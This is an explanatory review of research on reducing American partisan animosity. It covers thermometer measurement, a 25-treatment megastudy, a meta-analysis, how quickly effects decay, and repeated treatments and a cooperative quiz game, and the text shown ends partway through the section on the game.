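# Do efforts to reduce partisan animosity last, and should AI assistants pursue them?

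## What is affective polarization, and how is it measured?

Affective polarization is the gap between a person's warmth toward the party they support (the in-party) and their warmth toward the party they oppose (the out-party). Partisan animosity, the dislike of people who support the out-party, is one component of this gap. In the United States the gap has roughly doubled since the late 1970s. Many scholars link it to harms ranging from workplace discrimination to a weaker democracy, and a large research effort now aims to reduce it. For *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024) invited academics and practitioners to propose remedies and received 252 ideas from 419 people. They tested 25 of the ideas on 32,059 Americans. The treatments included a guided meditation, a trivia game and a chatbot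 that quizzed people on the views of each party's supporters.

Affective polarization differs from issue polarization, which is the distance between people's positions on policy. Two sisters can disagree about abortion and gun control and still be close enough to spend every holiday together. A man can also share his neighbor's views on taxes and immigration but think him selfish and untrustworthy because of the campaign sign on his lawn, which is affective polarization with hardly any issue polarization. *The evolving study of political polarization* (Erdogan, Jaworsky and colleagues, 2026) describes how scholars first studied disagreement over policy and later turned to feelings. According to the University of Arizona's *Party Attitudes*, an online guide to the survey data, feelings have moved apart more than policy views have over the past forty years.

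Antidemocratic attitudes are support for breaking electoral rules, curbing opponents' rights or using political violence. Someone who thinks their party's governor should stay in office after losing an election holds such an attitude, whether or not they dislike the other party. Voelkel and colleagues measured these attitudes separately from animosity, for instance by asking whether violence would be justified if the other party won more races. On scales from 0 to 100, Americans who had received no treatment averaged 68.1 for partisan animosity, 26.5 for support for undemocratic practices and 10.8 for support for partisan violence. They averaged 52.5 for willingness to vote for a candidate of their own party who had violated democratic principles.

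### The feeling thermometer and its two scores

Most of the evidence on feelings comes from one survey question. In the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey, respondents rate groups on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). According to the instructions reproduced in Good Authority's *Americans' views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025), a rating above 50 means the respondent feels favorable and warm toward the group, a rating below 50 means the respondent doesn't care much for it, and a rating of 50 means the respondent feels neither warm nor cold.

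Researchers draw two scores from the answers. One is out-party warmth alone, the rating a person gives to the other side. Many experimenters turn it upside down, so that a warmth of 30 becomes an animosity of 70, and a treatment that "reduces animosity by 5 points" has raised warmth by 5. The other score is a subtraction:

gap = in-party warmth − out-party warmth

Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2024), in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, use this gap for two-party systems. For systems with more parties, they subtract the average rating a person gives the other parties from the rating of their own party, giving more weight in the average to parties with more supporters.

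The gap has a drawback, which some invented numbers bring out.

| | In-party warmth | Out-party warmth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| After treatment A | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| After treatment B | 60 | 30 | 30 |

Treatment A makes people feel warmer toward their opponents. Treatment B makes them feel colder toward their own side and doesn't change how much they dislike their opponents. Both cut the gap by 10 points, so the last column alone doesn't show the difference.

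People's feelings toward their own party and toward the other party can each change. According to the *Election 2024 Report*, after the 2024 presidential election Democrats felt about 5% colder toward fellow Democrats, and Republicans felt about 5% warmer toward Democrats, but affective polarization across the whole sample did not change. As Bankert and Zingher (2026) observe in *Partisan Hearts, Polarized Minds?*, scholars increasingly recognize that strong attachment to one's own party does not inevitably bring hostility to the other. So out-party warmth is the first score to look at for a treatment meant to reduce hostility.

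### The American trend

According to the University of Arizona's figures from the ANES, Americans' average rating of the other party fell from 48.0 in 1978 to 20.6 in 2024, while their rating of their own party barely changed, from 70.7 to 70.1.

Experimenters often compare their results with this decline. They usually rely on a figure from Voelkel and colleagues, who report that animosity toward the other party rose by 21.9 points between 1978 and 2016, or about 0.6 points a year. (Voelkel and colleagues left out 2020 because the pandemic changed how the ANES collected its answers.) A treatment that lowers animosity by 3 points would then match about five years of the increase. The comparison only gives a sense of size, because a drop on a questionnaire minutes after a video differs in kind from a shift in a whole population over four decades.

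The size of the decline depends partly on how people were surveyed. In Good Authority's analysis, the average rating of the other party among people who spoke to a live interviewer fell from 48 in 1978 to 31 in 2016, a drop of 17 points instead of 21.9. People who answer on the web or on paper give ratings about 6 to 8 points lower, and the ANES added web interviews only in 2012, so the larger figure probably owes something to the change of method. A slower decline also makes a treatment's effect look larger when it is expressed in years. At 17 points, the yearly rate is about 0.45 points, so the same 3-point treatment would equal nearly seven years of change.

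The increase in the gap score is real, but its exact size depends on how the survey is conducted. Tyler and Iyengar (2023), in *Testing the Robustness of the ANES Feeling Thermometer Indicators of Affective Polarization*, found that the gap grew by 27.1 points between 1980 and 2020 with all interviews pooled, but by 18.9 when they used only face-to-face interviews and estimated what those would have shown in 2020. They do not say which method is more accurate, since people may exaggerate their hostility online or hide it from an interviewer. Good Authority favors the second explanation. Tyler and Iyengar also found that the ANES attracts too many committed partisans, but correcting for this reduces the rise since 1978 only from 30.9 points to 29.3.

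Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro compared affective polarization in twelve wealthy democracies over about four decades. They found that it rose fastest in the United States, though Switzerland's estimated rise was close. It rose more slowly in four other countries and fell in the remaining six. In their data, Americans' warmth toward other parties fell by 6.2 points a decade, close to the 0.6 points a year that experimenters quote.

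### Reading an experiment

Measuring a trend doesn't show what would reverse it, so researchers give some people a treatment, such as a video, a text or a conversation, and compare them with people who did not get it. A computer randomly assigns people to the groups, so the groups start out alike on average in age, party and hostility, and a difference between them afterwards is due to the treatment or to chance. Researchers call a difference statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one so large.

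A treatment's measured effect depends partly on what happens in the control group, the people who do not get the treatment. The megastudy by Voelkel and colleagues had two control groups. One received nothing, and the other received information about the three branches of American government. This civics lesson was not designed to improve relations between the parties, but it also lowered partisan animosity significantly. When a treatment does better than receiving nothing, part of its effect may therefore come from whatever made the civics lesson work.

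Preregistration guards against selective reporting. Before they collect data, researchers file a public plan that states their hypotheses and the analyses they will run. Without such a plan, a team could measure eight outcomes, analyze each in several ways, and report only the result that supported its hypothesis.

Studies report effects in percentage points (usually just "points") or in percentages, and the two are easy to confuse. On a scale from 0 to 100, a move from 30 to 35 is a rise of 5 points, or about 17 percent. The changes after the 2024 election quoted above are percentages, so for someone who had rated their own side at 70, a 5 percent fall would be 3.5 points.

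The other unit is Cohen's d, which lets a reader compare studies that used different scales:

d = (average of treatment group − average of control group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average. In the megastudy's control group it was 20.5 points for partisan animosity, so a treatment that lowered animosity by 4.1 points would have an effect of d = 0.2. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In a study where answers varied more, the same 4.1 points would give a smaller d.

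Most experiments measure feelings right after the treatment. To learn whether an effect lasts, researchers have to survey the same people again later. Voelkel and colleagues did so after about two weeks with 8,644 participants from the control groups and ten of the treatment groups. Retention is the share of the immediate effect that remains at the follow-up. If a treatment lowers animosity by 6 points at first and the difference two weeks later is 2 points, retention is one third.

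Some participants never answer the second invitation, which is called attrition. If equal numbers of similar people drop out of every group, the comparison stays fair but becomes less precise. But the comparison can be biased when the losses differ between groups. For example, if a video about friendly opponents irritates the most hostile viewers so much that they quit, the remaining viewers will look warmer than the control group even if the video changed nobody's mind.

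### Doubts about the measure

Someone who has just watched a film of political opponents becoming friends can guess what result the researchers hope for, and may rate the other party a few degrees warmer to please them. Researchers call this a demand effect. Voelkel and colleagues partly checked for it by giving each participant 50 cents to divide with a stranger from the other party, so that generosity cost the participant money. People in the control group that was shown nothing gave away 17.6 cents on average. Across the 25 treatments, those that raised thermometer ratings more also tended to raise gifts more, with a correlation of 0.83, and the team averaged the two measures into its animosity score. This is some evidence that the warmer ratings were not just a demand effect, but participants could also have given away a few more cents to please the researchers.

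The political scientist Morris Fiorina suspects that many people exaggerate their dislike of the other party in surveys to show support for their own. *What About Affective Polarization?* (2024) describes two friends at a baseball game, one in a Giants jersey and one in a Dodgers jersey, who would each rate the other team's fans at zero. Fiorina cites a survey in which about one baseball fan in five objected to a child marrying a fan of the rival team, roughly the share of Democrats who objected to a Republican in-law. He also points to studies in which nearly half of partisans' factual errors disappeared once researchers paid for correct answers. If he is right, hostility is lower than thermometer ratings suggest. Experiments are less affected, because people in the control group exaggerate too, so the exaggeration largely cancels out when the groups are compared. But if a treatment works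 by making people exaggerate less, warmer ratings would not reflect a change of feeling.

There is less evidence for a related worry, that the survey itself stirs up hostility. Tyler and Iyengar asked half of 1,000 respondents about forty political questions before the thermometer, and asked the other half questions about phones, food and leisure. The political questions did not widen the gap.

A Democrat who rates "Republicans" may be thinking of the family next door or of Donald Trump. Kingzette, in *Who Do You Loathe?*, asked each respondent to rate the parties, their politicians and their ordinary supporters, and concluded that much earlier research overestimates how much partisans dislike ordinary people on the other side. Until 1982 the ANES asked about "Democrats" and "Republicans", and afterwards about "the Democratic Party" and "the Republican Party", so some of the fall in ratings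 since 1978 may reflect the new wording. In the years when the survey asked about both, the two ratings correlated above 0.75, which Levine, in *affective polarization is symmetrical*, finds reassuring. That correlation means people who are cold toward the party tend to be cold toward its members, but everyone could still rate the members 10 points warmer than the party. A treatment that shows people likable opponents might also raise ratings just by making them think of a neighbor instead of a politician, without changing how they feel about either.

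Fiorina's more basic objection is that thermometer scores may reflect policy disagreement as much as dislike. Voters see the parties as further apart on policy than they once did, and people tend to like others less when they disagree with them. He reads recent research as suggesting that policy views contribute significantly to the scores. Affective and issue polarization are therefore harder to separate in the data than in their definitions.

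The scale also stops at 0, and many partisans already give that rating. Tyler and Iyengar report that the share who rated the other party at exactly 0 rose from 8% in 2000 to 40% in 2020, though part of that increase may come from the move to online interviews. If someone who already answers 0 becomes more hostile, their rating cannot fall. It may stay at 0 even if they soften slightly, for example from furious to very angry. Averages can hide who changed. A mean improvement of 5 points may come from everyone warming by 5, or from a fifth of participants warming by 25 while the rest, including the most hostile, do not change.

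## How much do short interventions reduce animosity, and how fast does the effect fade?

A short treatment, such as a four-minute video or a page of text, lowers partisan animosity by about 5 points out of 100 on average, and most of that reduction disappears within two weeks. The 2024 megastudy by Voelkel and colleagues, which compared 25 treatments in a single experiment, supports this conclusion. So does a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier experiments) in *Why Depolarization is Hard* by Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood (2025). Their estimates of the immediate effect are close, but they differ more on how much of it remains after two weeks.

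### The ideas behind the treatments

Most treatments draw on a few theories of why people dislike their political opponents. According to contact theory, people who meet members of a disliked group and get on with them come to think better of the whole group. For example, a Democrat who mends a fence with a Republican neighbor would come to like the neighbor more, and would also like Republicans she has never met a little more. Some researchers think contact only works under certain conditions. *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization* (Santoro and Broockman, 2022) lists these as equal status, cooperation, common goals and support from authorities. A single chat between strangers is unlikely to meet all of them.

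Watching contact between other people may be enough to reduce animosity. The megastudy's "positive contact video" began as a beer commercial, which *Political polarization threatens fairness and reciprocity in the USA* describes. Six people separately state their opinions on subjects such as feminism and climate change. They then assemble furniture in pairs before seeing recordings of each other's statements, with which they strongly disagree. Given the choice to leave or to stay and talk it over with a beer, all three pairs stay. The people in the film are British, so American viewers have to apply the lesson to the other party in their own country.

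Yu (2026), in *Affective Depolarization and Democratic Resilience in Anonymous Cross-Partisan Conversations*, analyzed 319 anonymous conversations between political opponents, with 794 participants and no facilitator. A language model labeled the 14,156 turns, with human checks. Curiosity tended to appear early. When people expressed surprise at how alike they were, or treated their differences as normal, signs of reduced social distance tended to follow. But the study did not randomize who felt surprised, so people who were already inclined to be friendly may simply have been quicker to notice similarities.

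Sympathetic portraits offer a likable example of the other party instead of a meeting. Someone who pictures the other party as an angry man on television then has someone else to think of. In one megastudy treatment, participants watched five short videos in which people described sides of themselves that others tend to overlook, followed by an animation about how democracy lets people with different views work together. In another, participants wrote about someone from the other party whom they liked and respected.

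Treatments based on shared identity remind people of a larger group that includes both parties. In one treatment, participants read that news media create polarization to enlarge their audiences, and that most Democrats and Republicans belong to an "exhausted majority" tired of it. Another used the argument that supporters of both parties share an American identity that entails supporting democracy and rejecting violence.

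Other treatments correct misperceptions. Partisans tend to overestimate how extreme and hostile the other side is, so researchers ask them to guess its views and then show them survey results. In one version, participants learned that their opponents' support for undemocratic actions was quite low. The choice of facts matters. Dolan (2026), in *Americans often fail to notice when Democrats and Republicans are moving in ...*, reports research in which showing people that both parties' opinions had shifted the same way reduced animosity, provided the message did not focus on the gaps that remain.

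The last group of treatments involves explaining why opponents believe what they do. In *Partisan Animosity as Blame*, Alam and Gill (2026) argue that partisan animosity is a form of blame, a hostile attitude toward people whose thoughts or actions seem immoral, and that blame depends on what we assume is going on in the other person's mind. For example, a man who interrupts a woman looks contemptuous, but we blame him less once we find out that he has lost the hearing in one ear and hadn't noticed her talking. Learning how someone came to their political views might likewise make those views easier to forgive.

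In four experiments reported in *Partisan animosity through the lens of blame* (Alam and Gill, 2024), participants read how one political opponent's beliefs had developed. They also read a message that unique experiences shape everyone's politics and a suggestion that future experiences could change opponents' minds. The treatment reduced cold feelings among both Democrats and Republicans in the first two experiments. In the later experiments, Democrats felt more compassion, while Republicans felt less anger, disgust and contempt but no more compassion.

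### Twenty-five treatments side by side

Before the megastudy, nobody could say which of these ideas worked best, because researchers had tested them on different people with different questions. Voelkel and colleagues asked all 32,059 of their participants the same questions. They recruited them from online survey panels, with quotas to match the country's Democrats and Republicans on key demographics. Eighteen of the 25 treatments had never appeared in earlier research.

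Twenty-three of the 25 treatments reduced partisan animosity significantly. The average reduction was 5.0 points, which the team equates with about eight years of the long-term rise, and the largest was 10.5. More treatments worked than people in the field had expected. *Megastudy Identifying Successful Interventions to Strengthen Americans' Democratic Attitudes* (Voelkel, Stagnaro and colleagues, 2022), a draft of the same study, reports that academics who work on the problem gave the treatments an average 47% chance of reducing animosity, and practitioners who work on it gave them 56%.

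The treatments differed a great deal in strength:

| Treatment | Main idea | Change in animosity (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive contact video | Contact, seen on film | −10.5 |
| Exhausted majority | Shared identity | −10.2 |
| Common national identity | Shared identity | −9.2 |
| Sympathetic personal narratives | Sympathetic portraits | −9.0 |
| Moral similarities and differences | Explanation | −5.1 |
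| Party overlap on policies | Corrected misperceptions | −3.4 |
| Chatbot quiz on policy views | Corrected misperceptions | −3.3 |
| Opponents' experiences of harm | Explanation | −2.1 |
| Imagining oneself born into other circumstances | Explanation | −1.8 |
| Violence is ineffective | Less threat | −0.9 (not significant) |
| Own party will keep winning | Less threat | +0.6 (not significant) |

The two strongest treatments are a film about strangers who disagree and come to like each other, and a text that criticizes the news media. The text might work partly because it gives both parties someone else to be angry at, but a shared enemy doesn't guarantee a large effect. A video that named the superrich as the common enemy of most Democrats and Republicans lowered animosity by less than 1.8 points.

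The two treatments that failed both tried to make opponents seem less threatening. One told people that their own party was dominating American politics and would continue to, and the other told them that violent protest achieves less than peaceful protest. Neither gave participants any reason to like the other side. In the 2022 draft, Voelkel and colleagues found that in many of the treatments that reduced animosity, participants also felt more empathy for their opponents and saw them as more similar to themselves. These correlations don't establish that empathy or perceived similarity caused the reduction, but they fit the strong results for portraits and shared identities.

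The weak effect of the explanatory treatments is harder to reconcile with the blame theory. For example, Republican participants read about a person who opposes guns because their friend was murdered by someone who got a gun without a proper background check. Across both parties, treatments of this kind lowered animosity by only 2.1 points. Alam and Gill combined a life story with a general message about experience and a hint that people can change. This combination may be stronger than its parts, but it is hard to know without testing both versions in one experiment.

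One of the megastudy's control groups received a civics lesson, which lowered animosity by somewhere between 1.8 and 2.1 points, about as much as the two weakest explanatory treatments. The average treatment lowered animosity by roughly 5 points compared with no treatment, but only roughly 3 points compared with the lesson. The strongest treatments lowered it by about 8 points more than the lesson did.

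Even these figures come from favorable conditions. The participants were paid to take a survey, and people who come across the same film while scrolling through their phones may ignore it. Voelkel and colleagues point out that people outside a survey also see messages that contradict the treatment. A campaign that showed the beer commercial to millions of people would probably reduce animosity by less than 10 points per person.

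The meta-analysis gives nearly the same average. Holliday and colleagues pooled 77 treatments from 25 published studies and found a mean shift of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale. Journals are more likely to publish experiments that work, so an average of published results can be too high. The megastudy had no such filter after the data came in, since the team reported all 25 treatments, including the failures. The similar averages therefore suggest that selective publication has not inflated the meta-analysis much. (The comparison isn't perfect, because the megastudy's organizers had picked the 25 most promising ideas out of 252.)

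Whether 5 points is a lot depends on the comparison. In *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred*, Westwood's university, Dartmouth, compares the meta-analysis's average gain with a 7% rise in animosity between the 2016 and 2020 elections alone. Put that way, the gain sounds much less impressive than eight years of progress. But the 2020 figure is less certain because the ANES changed its method that year.

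### Real conversations between opponents

Many organizations that try to bring Americans together prefer live conversation to cheaper videos and texts. Santoro and Broockman tested such conversations by pairing Democrats with Republicans for video calls. In their first experiment, 478 people talked for about twelve minutes about what a perfect day would look like. Everyone had a partner from the other party, but the researchers told only the treatment group this, just before the call began.

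This design isolates the effect of knowing that a pleasant stranger is a political opponent. People who knew their partner was an opponent rated the other party's voters 9 degrees warmer than the control group did (d = 0.34), while their ratings of their own party's voters did not change. Both results count against a general good mood as the explanation, since enjoying a chat would have warmed both groups equally and would not have affected only ratings of the other party.

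The second experiment, with 338 people, repeated the perfect-day conversation and found a similar effect (d = 0.41). Other pairs discussed either what they liked about their own party or what they disliked about the other one. Neither political topic raised warmth significantly, and the two political groups together ended up significantly colder than the perfect-day group. People who discussed what they liked about their own party also felt less listened to than the control group.

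Talking about politics may sometimes reduce animosity. Santoro and Broockman's estimate for discussing the other party's flaws was positive (d = 0.15) but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. They included this topic because partisans are often willing to criticize their own party, so a conversation about flaws can uncover agreement. *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters* reports that discussions between supporters of opposing parties immediately raised sympathy for the other side by 1.19 points on an 11-point scale (d = 0.43), although the gain was smaller when the partners disagreed. The control group in that study was still waiting for its discussion, so the estimate includes any benefit of friendly conversation in general. Both experiments suggest that disagreement weakens the effect.

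Santoro and Broockman surveyed the participants in their first experiment again after about three months. The difference in warmth had vanished (d = −0.02), and so had an initial gain in the belief that opponents respect one's own party. The sample was too small to rule out a remaining difference of a degree or two, but most of the original 9 degrees had clearly gone. There was no survey in between, so we don't know when the effect faded.

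### Two weeks later

The megastudy has a follow-up at a shorter interval, but the team only had enough money to retest ten treatments. According to Voelkel and colleagues' 2022 draft, the team chose them when 70% of the data had come in, mainly for strong performance but also for variety. The ten included the seven with the largest initial effects on animosity.

After two weeks, six of the ten still reduced animosity significantly. Across all ten, the effect was 32% of its original size. The four strongest treatments fared as follows, with the immediate effects from the published study and the later ones from the draft:

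| Treatment | Immediate reduction (points) | Reduction after two weeks (points) | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive contact video | 10.5 | 4.1 | 39% |
| Exhausted majority | 10.2 | 4.5 | 44% |
| Common national identity | 9.2 | 4.0 | 43% |
| Sympathetic personal narratives | 9.0 | 2.7 | 30% |

The other two lasting treatments corrected misperceptions. They were the quiz about opponents' support for undemocratic actions (3.4 points after two weeks) and a film in which Democrats and Republicans learn that the other side is less extreme than they thought (2.9 points). All six lasting treatments were among the seven that had been strongest at the start. The effect of the seventh, a text arguing that empathy makes one's own side more persuasive, had shrunk to 0.3 points. The civics lesson, two endorsements of democracy by politicians and a video about democratic collapse had started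 out weaker, and none still had a detectable effect.

These numbers are rough estimates. Of the 16,780 people who had answered the main questions in the first survey and were eligible to return, only 8,644 (51.5%) did. The researchers gave extra weight to returning participants who resembled those who had dropped out, which corrects for differences they measured but not for others. The smaller sample also leaves wide margins of error. For the contact video, plausible values for the remaining effect range from about 1.5 to 6.6 points, or 14% to 63% of the original effect.

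The effect faded faster in the meta-analysis. Dartmouth reports that 75% of the initial reduction in animosity was gone after one week and almost all of it after two, when about a third of the effect remained in the megastudy.

### Why the two retention figures differ

The most obvious reason is that the megastudy's 32% comes mostly from the best of 25 treatments, whereas the meta-analysis covers good and mediocre ones alike. A weak treatment is less likely to have a detectable lasting effect. If an effect starts at 2 points and a third of it lasts, the remaining 0.7 points would be too small to detect in a survey with a margin of error of more than 2 points.

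That explains why fewer weak treatments pass a significance test, but a weak treatment could still keep the same share of its effect as a strong one. The choice of strong treatments raises the 32% only if strong treatments also fade more slowly, and they may. The four strongest kept between 30% and 44% of their initial effects, while the three weaker treatments in the retest, which began with reductions of roughly 2 to 5 points each, together kept about a fifth. The evidence is weak because each estimate has an error of more than a point, and the empathy text shows that an effect can start large and still vanish.

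Choosing the treatments that performed best can also bias the figure in the opposite direction. Some treatments look best partly through luck, which is unlikely to recur, so their measured effects shrink at the next measurement even if nobody's feelings have changed. With roughly a thousand people in each treatment group, luck probably played a small role here.

The measures also differ, because the megastudy's animosity score includes gifts of money, and the effect on giving may fade at a different speed from the effect on thermometer ratings. A meta-analysis can mislead because it pools experiments by different teams. If the teams that waited two weeks happened to test weaker treatments than the teams that waited one, the pooled effect would seem to fade faster than the effect of any single treatment.

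The meta-analysis is probably the better guide to a typical short treatment, because it covers many more treatments and they weren't selected through a contest. The megastudy's figure of one third is more relevant to the best videos and texts now known.

### Half-lives

A half-life, the time it takes for half of an effect to disappear, puts the two results on the same footing. The simplest model is exponential decay, in which an effect loses the same fraction of what is left every day. If h is the half-life in days, then after t days

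share remaining = (1/2)^(t ÷ h)

and solving for the half-life gives

h = t × ln 2 ÷ ln(1 ÷ share remaining)

In the meta-analysis, a quarter of the effect remained after 7 days, which implies a half-life of 3.5 days. In the megastudy, 32% remained after 14 days, which implies a half-life of about 8.5 days.

| Days after treatment | Share left with a half-life of 3.5 days | Share left with a half-life of 8.5 days |
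|---|---|---|
| 7 | 25% | 57% |
| 14 | 6% | 32% |
| 30 | 0.3% | 9% |
| 90 | almost 0% | less than 0.1% |

The two-week result is a small check on the shorter half-life, which was calculated only from the one-week figure. At that rate, 6% of the effect, or a third of a point out of 5.4, would remain after two weeks, which agrees with the report that the effects had almost completely gone by then. Both half-lives also fit the absence of any effect three months after the perfect-day conversations.

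But the model assumes that the daily rate of loss never changes, that the effect eventually falls to zero, and that one rate describes all treatments and all people. Any of these assumptions could be wrong. Suppose a quarter of the megastudy's effect were permanent and the rest faded with a half-life of about 4 days. The share remaining at two weeks would again be 32%. After three months, though, 2.5 points of a 10-point effect would remain, compared with almost none under the simple model. A single follow-up can't distinguish the two. Researchers would need to survey the same people several times, for instance after a day, a week, a month and three months.

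The uncertainty in the retention estimates also carries over to the half-lives. For the contact video alone, the plausible range of retention corresponds to a half-life of 5 days to 3 weeks. The half-lives are therefore best read as "days to a few weeks", and they are little evidence of whether a small part of the effect lasts.

### Why the effect fades

The treatments may never have changed people's underlying feelings. The sociologist Keskintürk (2025), in *Experiments Can't Reduce Partisan Animosity*, argues that a treatment briefly brings certain considerations to mind but leaves a person's lasting dispositions unchanged. Someone who has just watched five likable strangers thinks of them when answering the thermometer question. Two weeks later, that person thinks of whoever usually comes to mind, perhaps a politician. Keskintürk supports this with research showing that people's attitudes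 mostly stay near a personal baseline throughout adult life.

The rapid loss in the first week fits this account, but it fits equally well with some participants having first given warmer answers to please the researchers. The 4-point effect that remained for the strongest treatments after two weeks is harder to explain this way, because participants were then answering a new survey that did not show them the video again. Some may have remembered the video when they saw the questions, but a memory that still affects someone's answers after two weeks is already a modest change in how they think about the other party.

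A passing good mood is a less likely explanation for the fade. The control group in Santoro and Broockman's experiment had equally pleasant conversations, so mood should not have contributed to the 9-degree difference between the groups, yet that difference still disappeared.

Effects may also fade because of what people return to after the experiment. In Dartmouth's account, Westwood describes individual efforts as "up against a powerful, unending tide" as long as politics and media reward outrage. Before their follow-up, Santoro and Broockman predicted that effects would fade partly because people go back to the social settings that polarized them. For example, a woman who enjoyed a call with a Republican may go home to the same group chat, news programs and dinner-table jokes about Republicans.

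It is plausible that everyday politics wears the effect away, but the evidence is mostly indirect. The long-term rise in animosity is too slow to explain the fading, since at 0.6 points a year it adds only about 0.02 points in two weeks. The control group also lives through the same two weeks of news, so everyday politics can explain the fading only if it pulls treated people back to their old level faster than it moves everyone else. An experiment could test this by treating people, randomly assigning them to see more or less hostile political content afterwards, and comparing how quickly the effect fades in each group.

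Santoro and Broockman also suggest that fading depends on how deeply people think about a treatment. A conversation about a perfect day is enjoyable but teaches little about politics, and people tend to retain new information when they have worked to understand it. If so, treatments that convey facts should last longer than those that mainly create a good impression. The megastudy offers some weak support. The quiz about undemocratic actions, in which people commit to a guess and then see the correct answer, kept at least 38% of its effect, and the exhausted-majority text kept 44%, compared with 30% for the sympathetic portraits. But the margins of error are too wide to say that these shares differ, and the empathy text, which also contained an argument, kept almost none of its effect.

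Some of the fading may occur because the effects of a single message tend to wear off, whatever its subject. *Dynamic Persuasion*, which reports experiments on partisan media, found that the persuasive effect of one short article or video clip could last up to a week. That is on the same order as the half-lives above, although the experiments measured persuasion rather than warmth toward a party.

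The remedy depends on why the effect fades. If treatments only bring pleasant examples to mind for a while, people would need to encounter such examples regularly. If hostile surroundings wear the effect away, those surroundings have to change. Voelkel and colleagues recommend both remedies and think lasting effects probably require stronger or repeated exposure through institutions such as schools, the news and social media feeds. Holliday and colleagues are more doubtful about repetition because combining or repeating treatments in their own experiments did not make the effects substantially larger or longer-lasting.

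## Does repetition help, and what has lasted for months?

Combining or repeating short treatments has had mixed results. Two large experiments found no clear benefit, but in a third study, three short treatments spread over a week reduced animosity for at least a month. The longest-lasting gains in warmth from a single session come from an online quiz game in which a Democrat and a Republican play as partners for about an hour. Its developers still detected some effects four months later.

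### Stacking and boosters

Researchers can add to a treatment in two ways. Stacking means giving people several treatments in one sitting. Someone who watches a film about likable opponents and then takes a quiz that corrects a misperception might warm to the other party more than someone who does only one of the two. A booster repeats a treatment later to renew or prolong the first effect. It might slow the fading of that effect, just as going over a list of French verbs again helps a student forget them more slowly.

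Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood tested both stacking and booster treatments alongside their meta-analysis. According to Dartmouth, the stacking experiment had 3,500 participants and the booster experiment had more than 5,000, and the extra treatments did not make the effects significantly larger or more durable.

*Why Depolarization is Hard* reports no evidence of "substantially" larger or more durable reductions, which leaves room for a small benefit. Suppose an experiment compared two groups of 1,000 people who differed only in whether they got a booster, and answers varied as much as they did in the megastudy. The margin of error would be about 1.8 points, so the experiment would probably miss a 1-point benefit from the booster. But an extra point wouldn't change the practical conclusion much.

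Two treatments that each have a 5-point effect apparently don't have a 10-point effect when stacked. Stacking may fail because different treatments do much the same thing. Someone who has just pictured one likable opponent may gain little from picturing another five minutes later. Another possible reason is that people lose interest in long surveys.

Repeating a message made its effect last longer in an experiment on climate change opinions, at least for a while. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* followed 2,588 people through five surveys, up to ten weeks after the first message. Some received one persuasive message and others three, either two days or a week apart. One week after treatment, 83% of the effect remained among people who got three messages, compared with 32% among those who got one. But three messages were no more persuasive than one, and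 according to the paper's full title, durability improves "only in the short term".

If one message and three messages both moved opinion by 6 points at first, about 2 points would remain after a week with one message and 5 with three. Repetition could therefore slow the fading without increasing the initial effect. But opinions about climate policy may change differently from feelings about people, and Holliday and colleagues did not find this benefit for partisan animosity.

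### Three treatments in a week

In *Durably reducing partisan animosity through multiple scalable treatments*, Hall, Solomon and colleagues (2025) found that three brief treatments over a week reduced animosity for at least a month. The treatments showed supporters of both parties getting along, receiving accurate information about each other's views and learning what they had in common. Five of the six authors also worked on the megastudy, where films and texts with similar themes had done well.

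The treatments also improved participants' feelings toward a particular person they knew who supported the other party. Each participant named this person before the treatments began. If they had chosen afterward, people who had just watched a heartwarming film might have picked a nicer acquaintance. Ratings of a named person also avoid the doubt about whom people have in mind when they rate "Republicans".

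This result doesn't necessarily contradict the booster experiment, because the two studies tested different things. Holliday and colleagues tested whether several treatments work better than one. Hall and colleagues mainly found that three treatments reduce animosity, which doesn't establish that three work better than one. The results could both be true if a good treatment leaves a small effect after a month no matter how often people receive it.

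That possibility is hard to reconcile with the faster estimates of fading. Even with a half-life of 8.5 days, a 10-point effect would shrink to about 0.9 points after 30 days, too small for most experiments to detect. So either spacing out three treatments did help, or part of the effect fades much more slowly than the rest.

The choice of treatments could also explain the difference. Hall and colleagues' treatments showed members of both parties responding to each other, whereas the 77 treatments in the meta-analysis ranged from corrected misperceptions to party leaders' calls for civility. Repeating a weak message may only repeat its weak effect. But the effects of content like Hall and colleagues' do not last on their own. The Institute for American Values describes an experiment by More in Common, an organization that studies political division, in which participants watched a member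 of the other party and then saw someone from their own party react. Animosity was 22 points lower among Republicans and 18 points lower among Democrats, a very large effect for this field, but it was back at its starting level one week later.

The measures and follow-ups differ as well. A reduction "persists" when researchers can still distinguish it from zero, so an effect that persists for a month may be much smaller than it was on the first day. Improved attitudes toward a named acquaintance might outlast improved attitudes toward a party, because people meet the acquaintance again and may get a friendlier response when they are friendlier themselves. The cleanest way to settle the disagreement would be to randomly assign people to receive one, two or three of the treatments that Hall and colleagues used and survey everyone again after a month.

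### An hour as teammates

Tango is an online quiz game that pairs a Democrat with a Republican. In *Defusing political animosity in the United States with a cooperative online quiz game*, Woodley, DeFilippis and colleagues (2025) tested it on 4,493 people in five randomized experiments, four of which they preregistered.

The two partners are anonymous and talk by text chat. Each answers some get-to-know-you questions and later takes a quiz on the other's answers. They agree on answers to three timed rounds of trivia, score points as a team and can sometimes win prizes. According to the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Can a Game Help Heal Division* (2026), an article by one of the project's funders, the less divisive questions come first so that the players already feel like a team when they reach the harder topics.

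The questions are chosen so that each partner knows things the other doesn't. Harvard Gazette's *Social media fueled divisions. Teaming up may help heal* gives examples. Democrats are more likely to be able to name the main characters in the television series *Stranger Things*, and Republicans the family in *Duck Dynasty*. People on the left are more likely to know that immigrants commit relatively few crimes, and people on the right that assault-style weapons account for relatively few gun deaths. A player who ignores a partner's political knowledge will therefore lose points.

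A brief by the Tango team (2024) reports that playing the game for an hour with a political opponent raised warmth toward the other party by an average of 9 degrees. The brief equates this gain with 15 years of rising polarization, while Greene (2024), one of the game's creators, equates it with about 19 years in the slides for *Building a Bigger Us*. Such conversions are rough.

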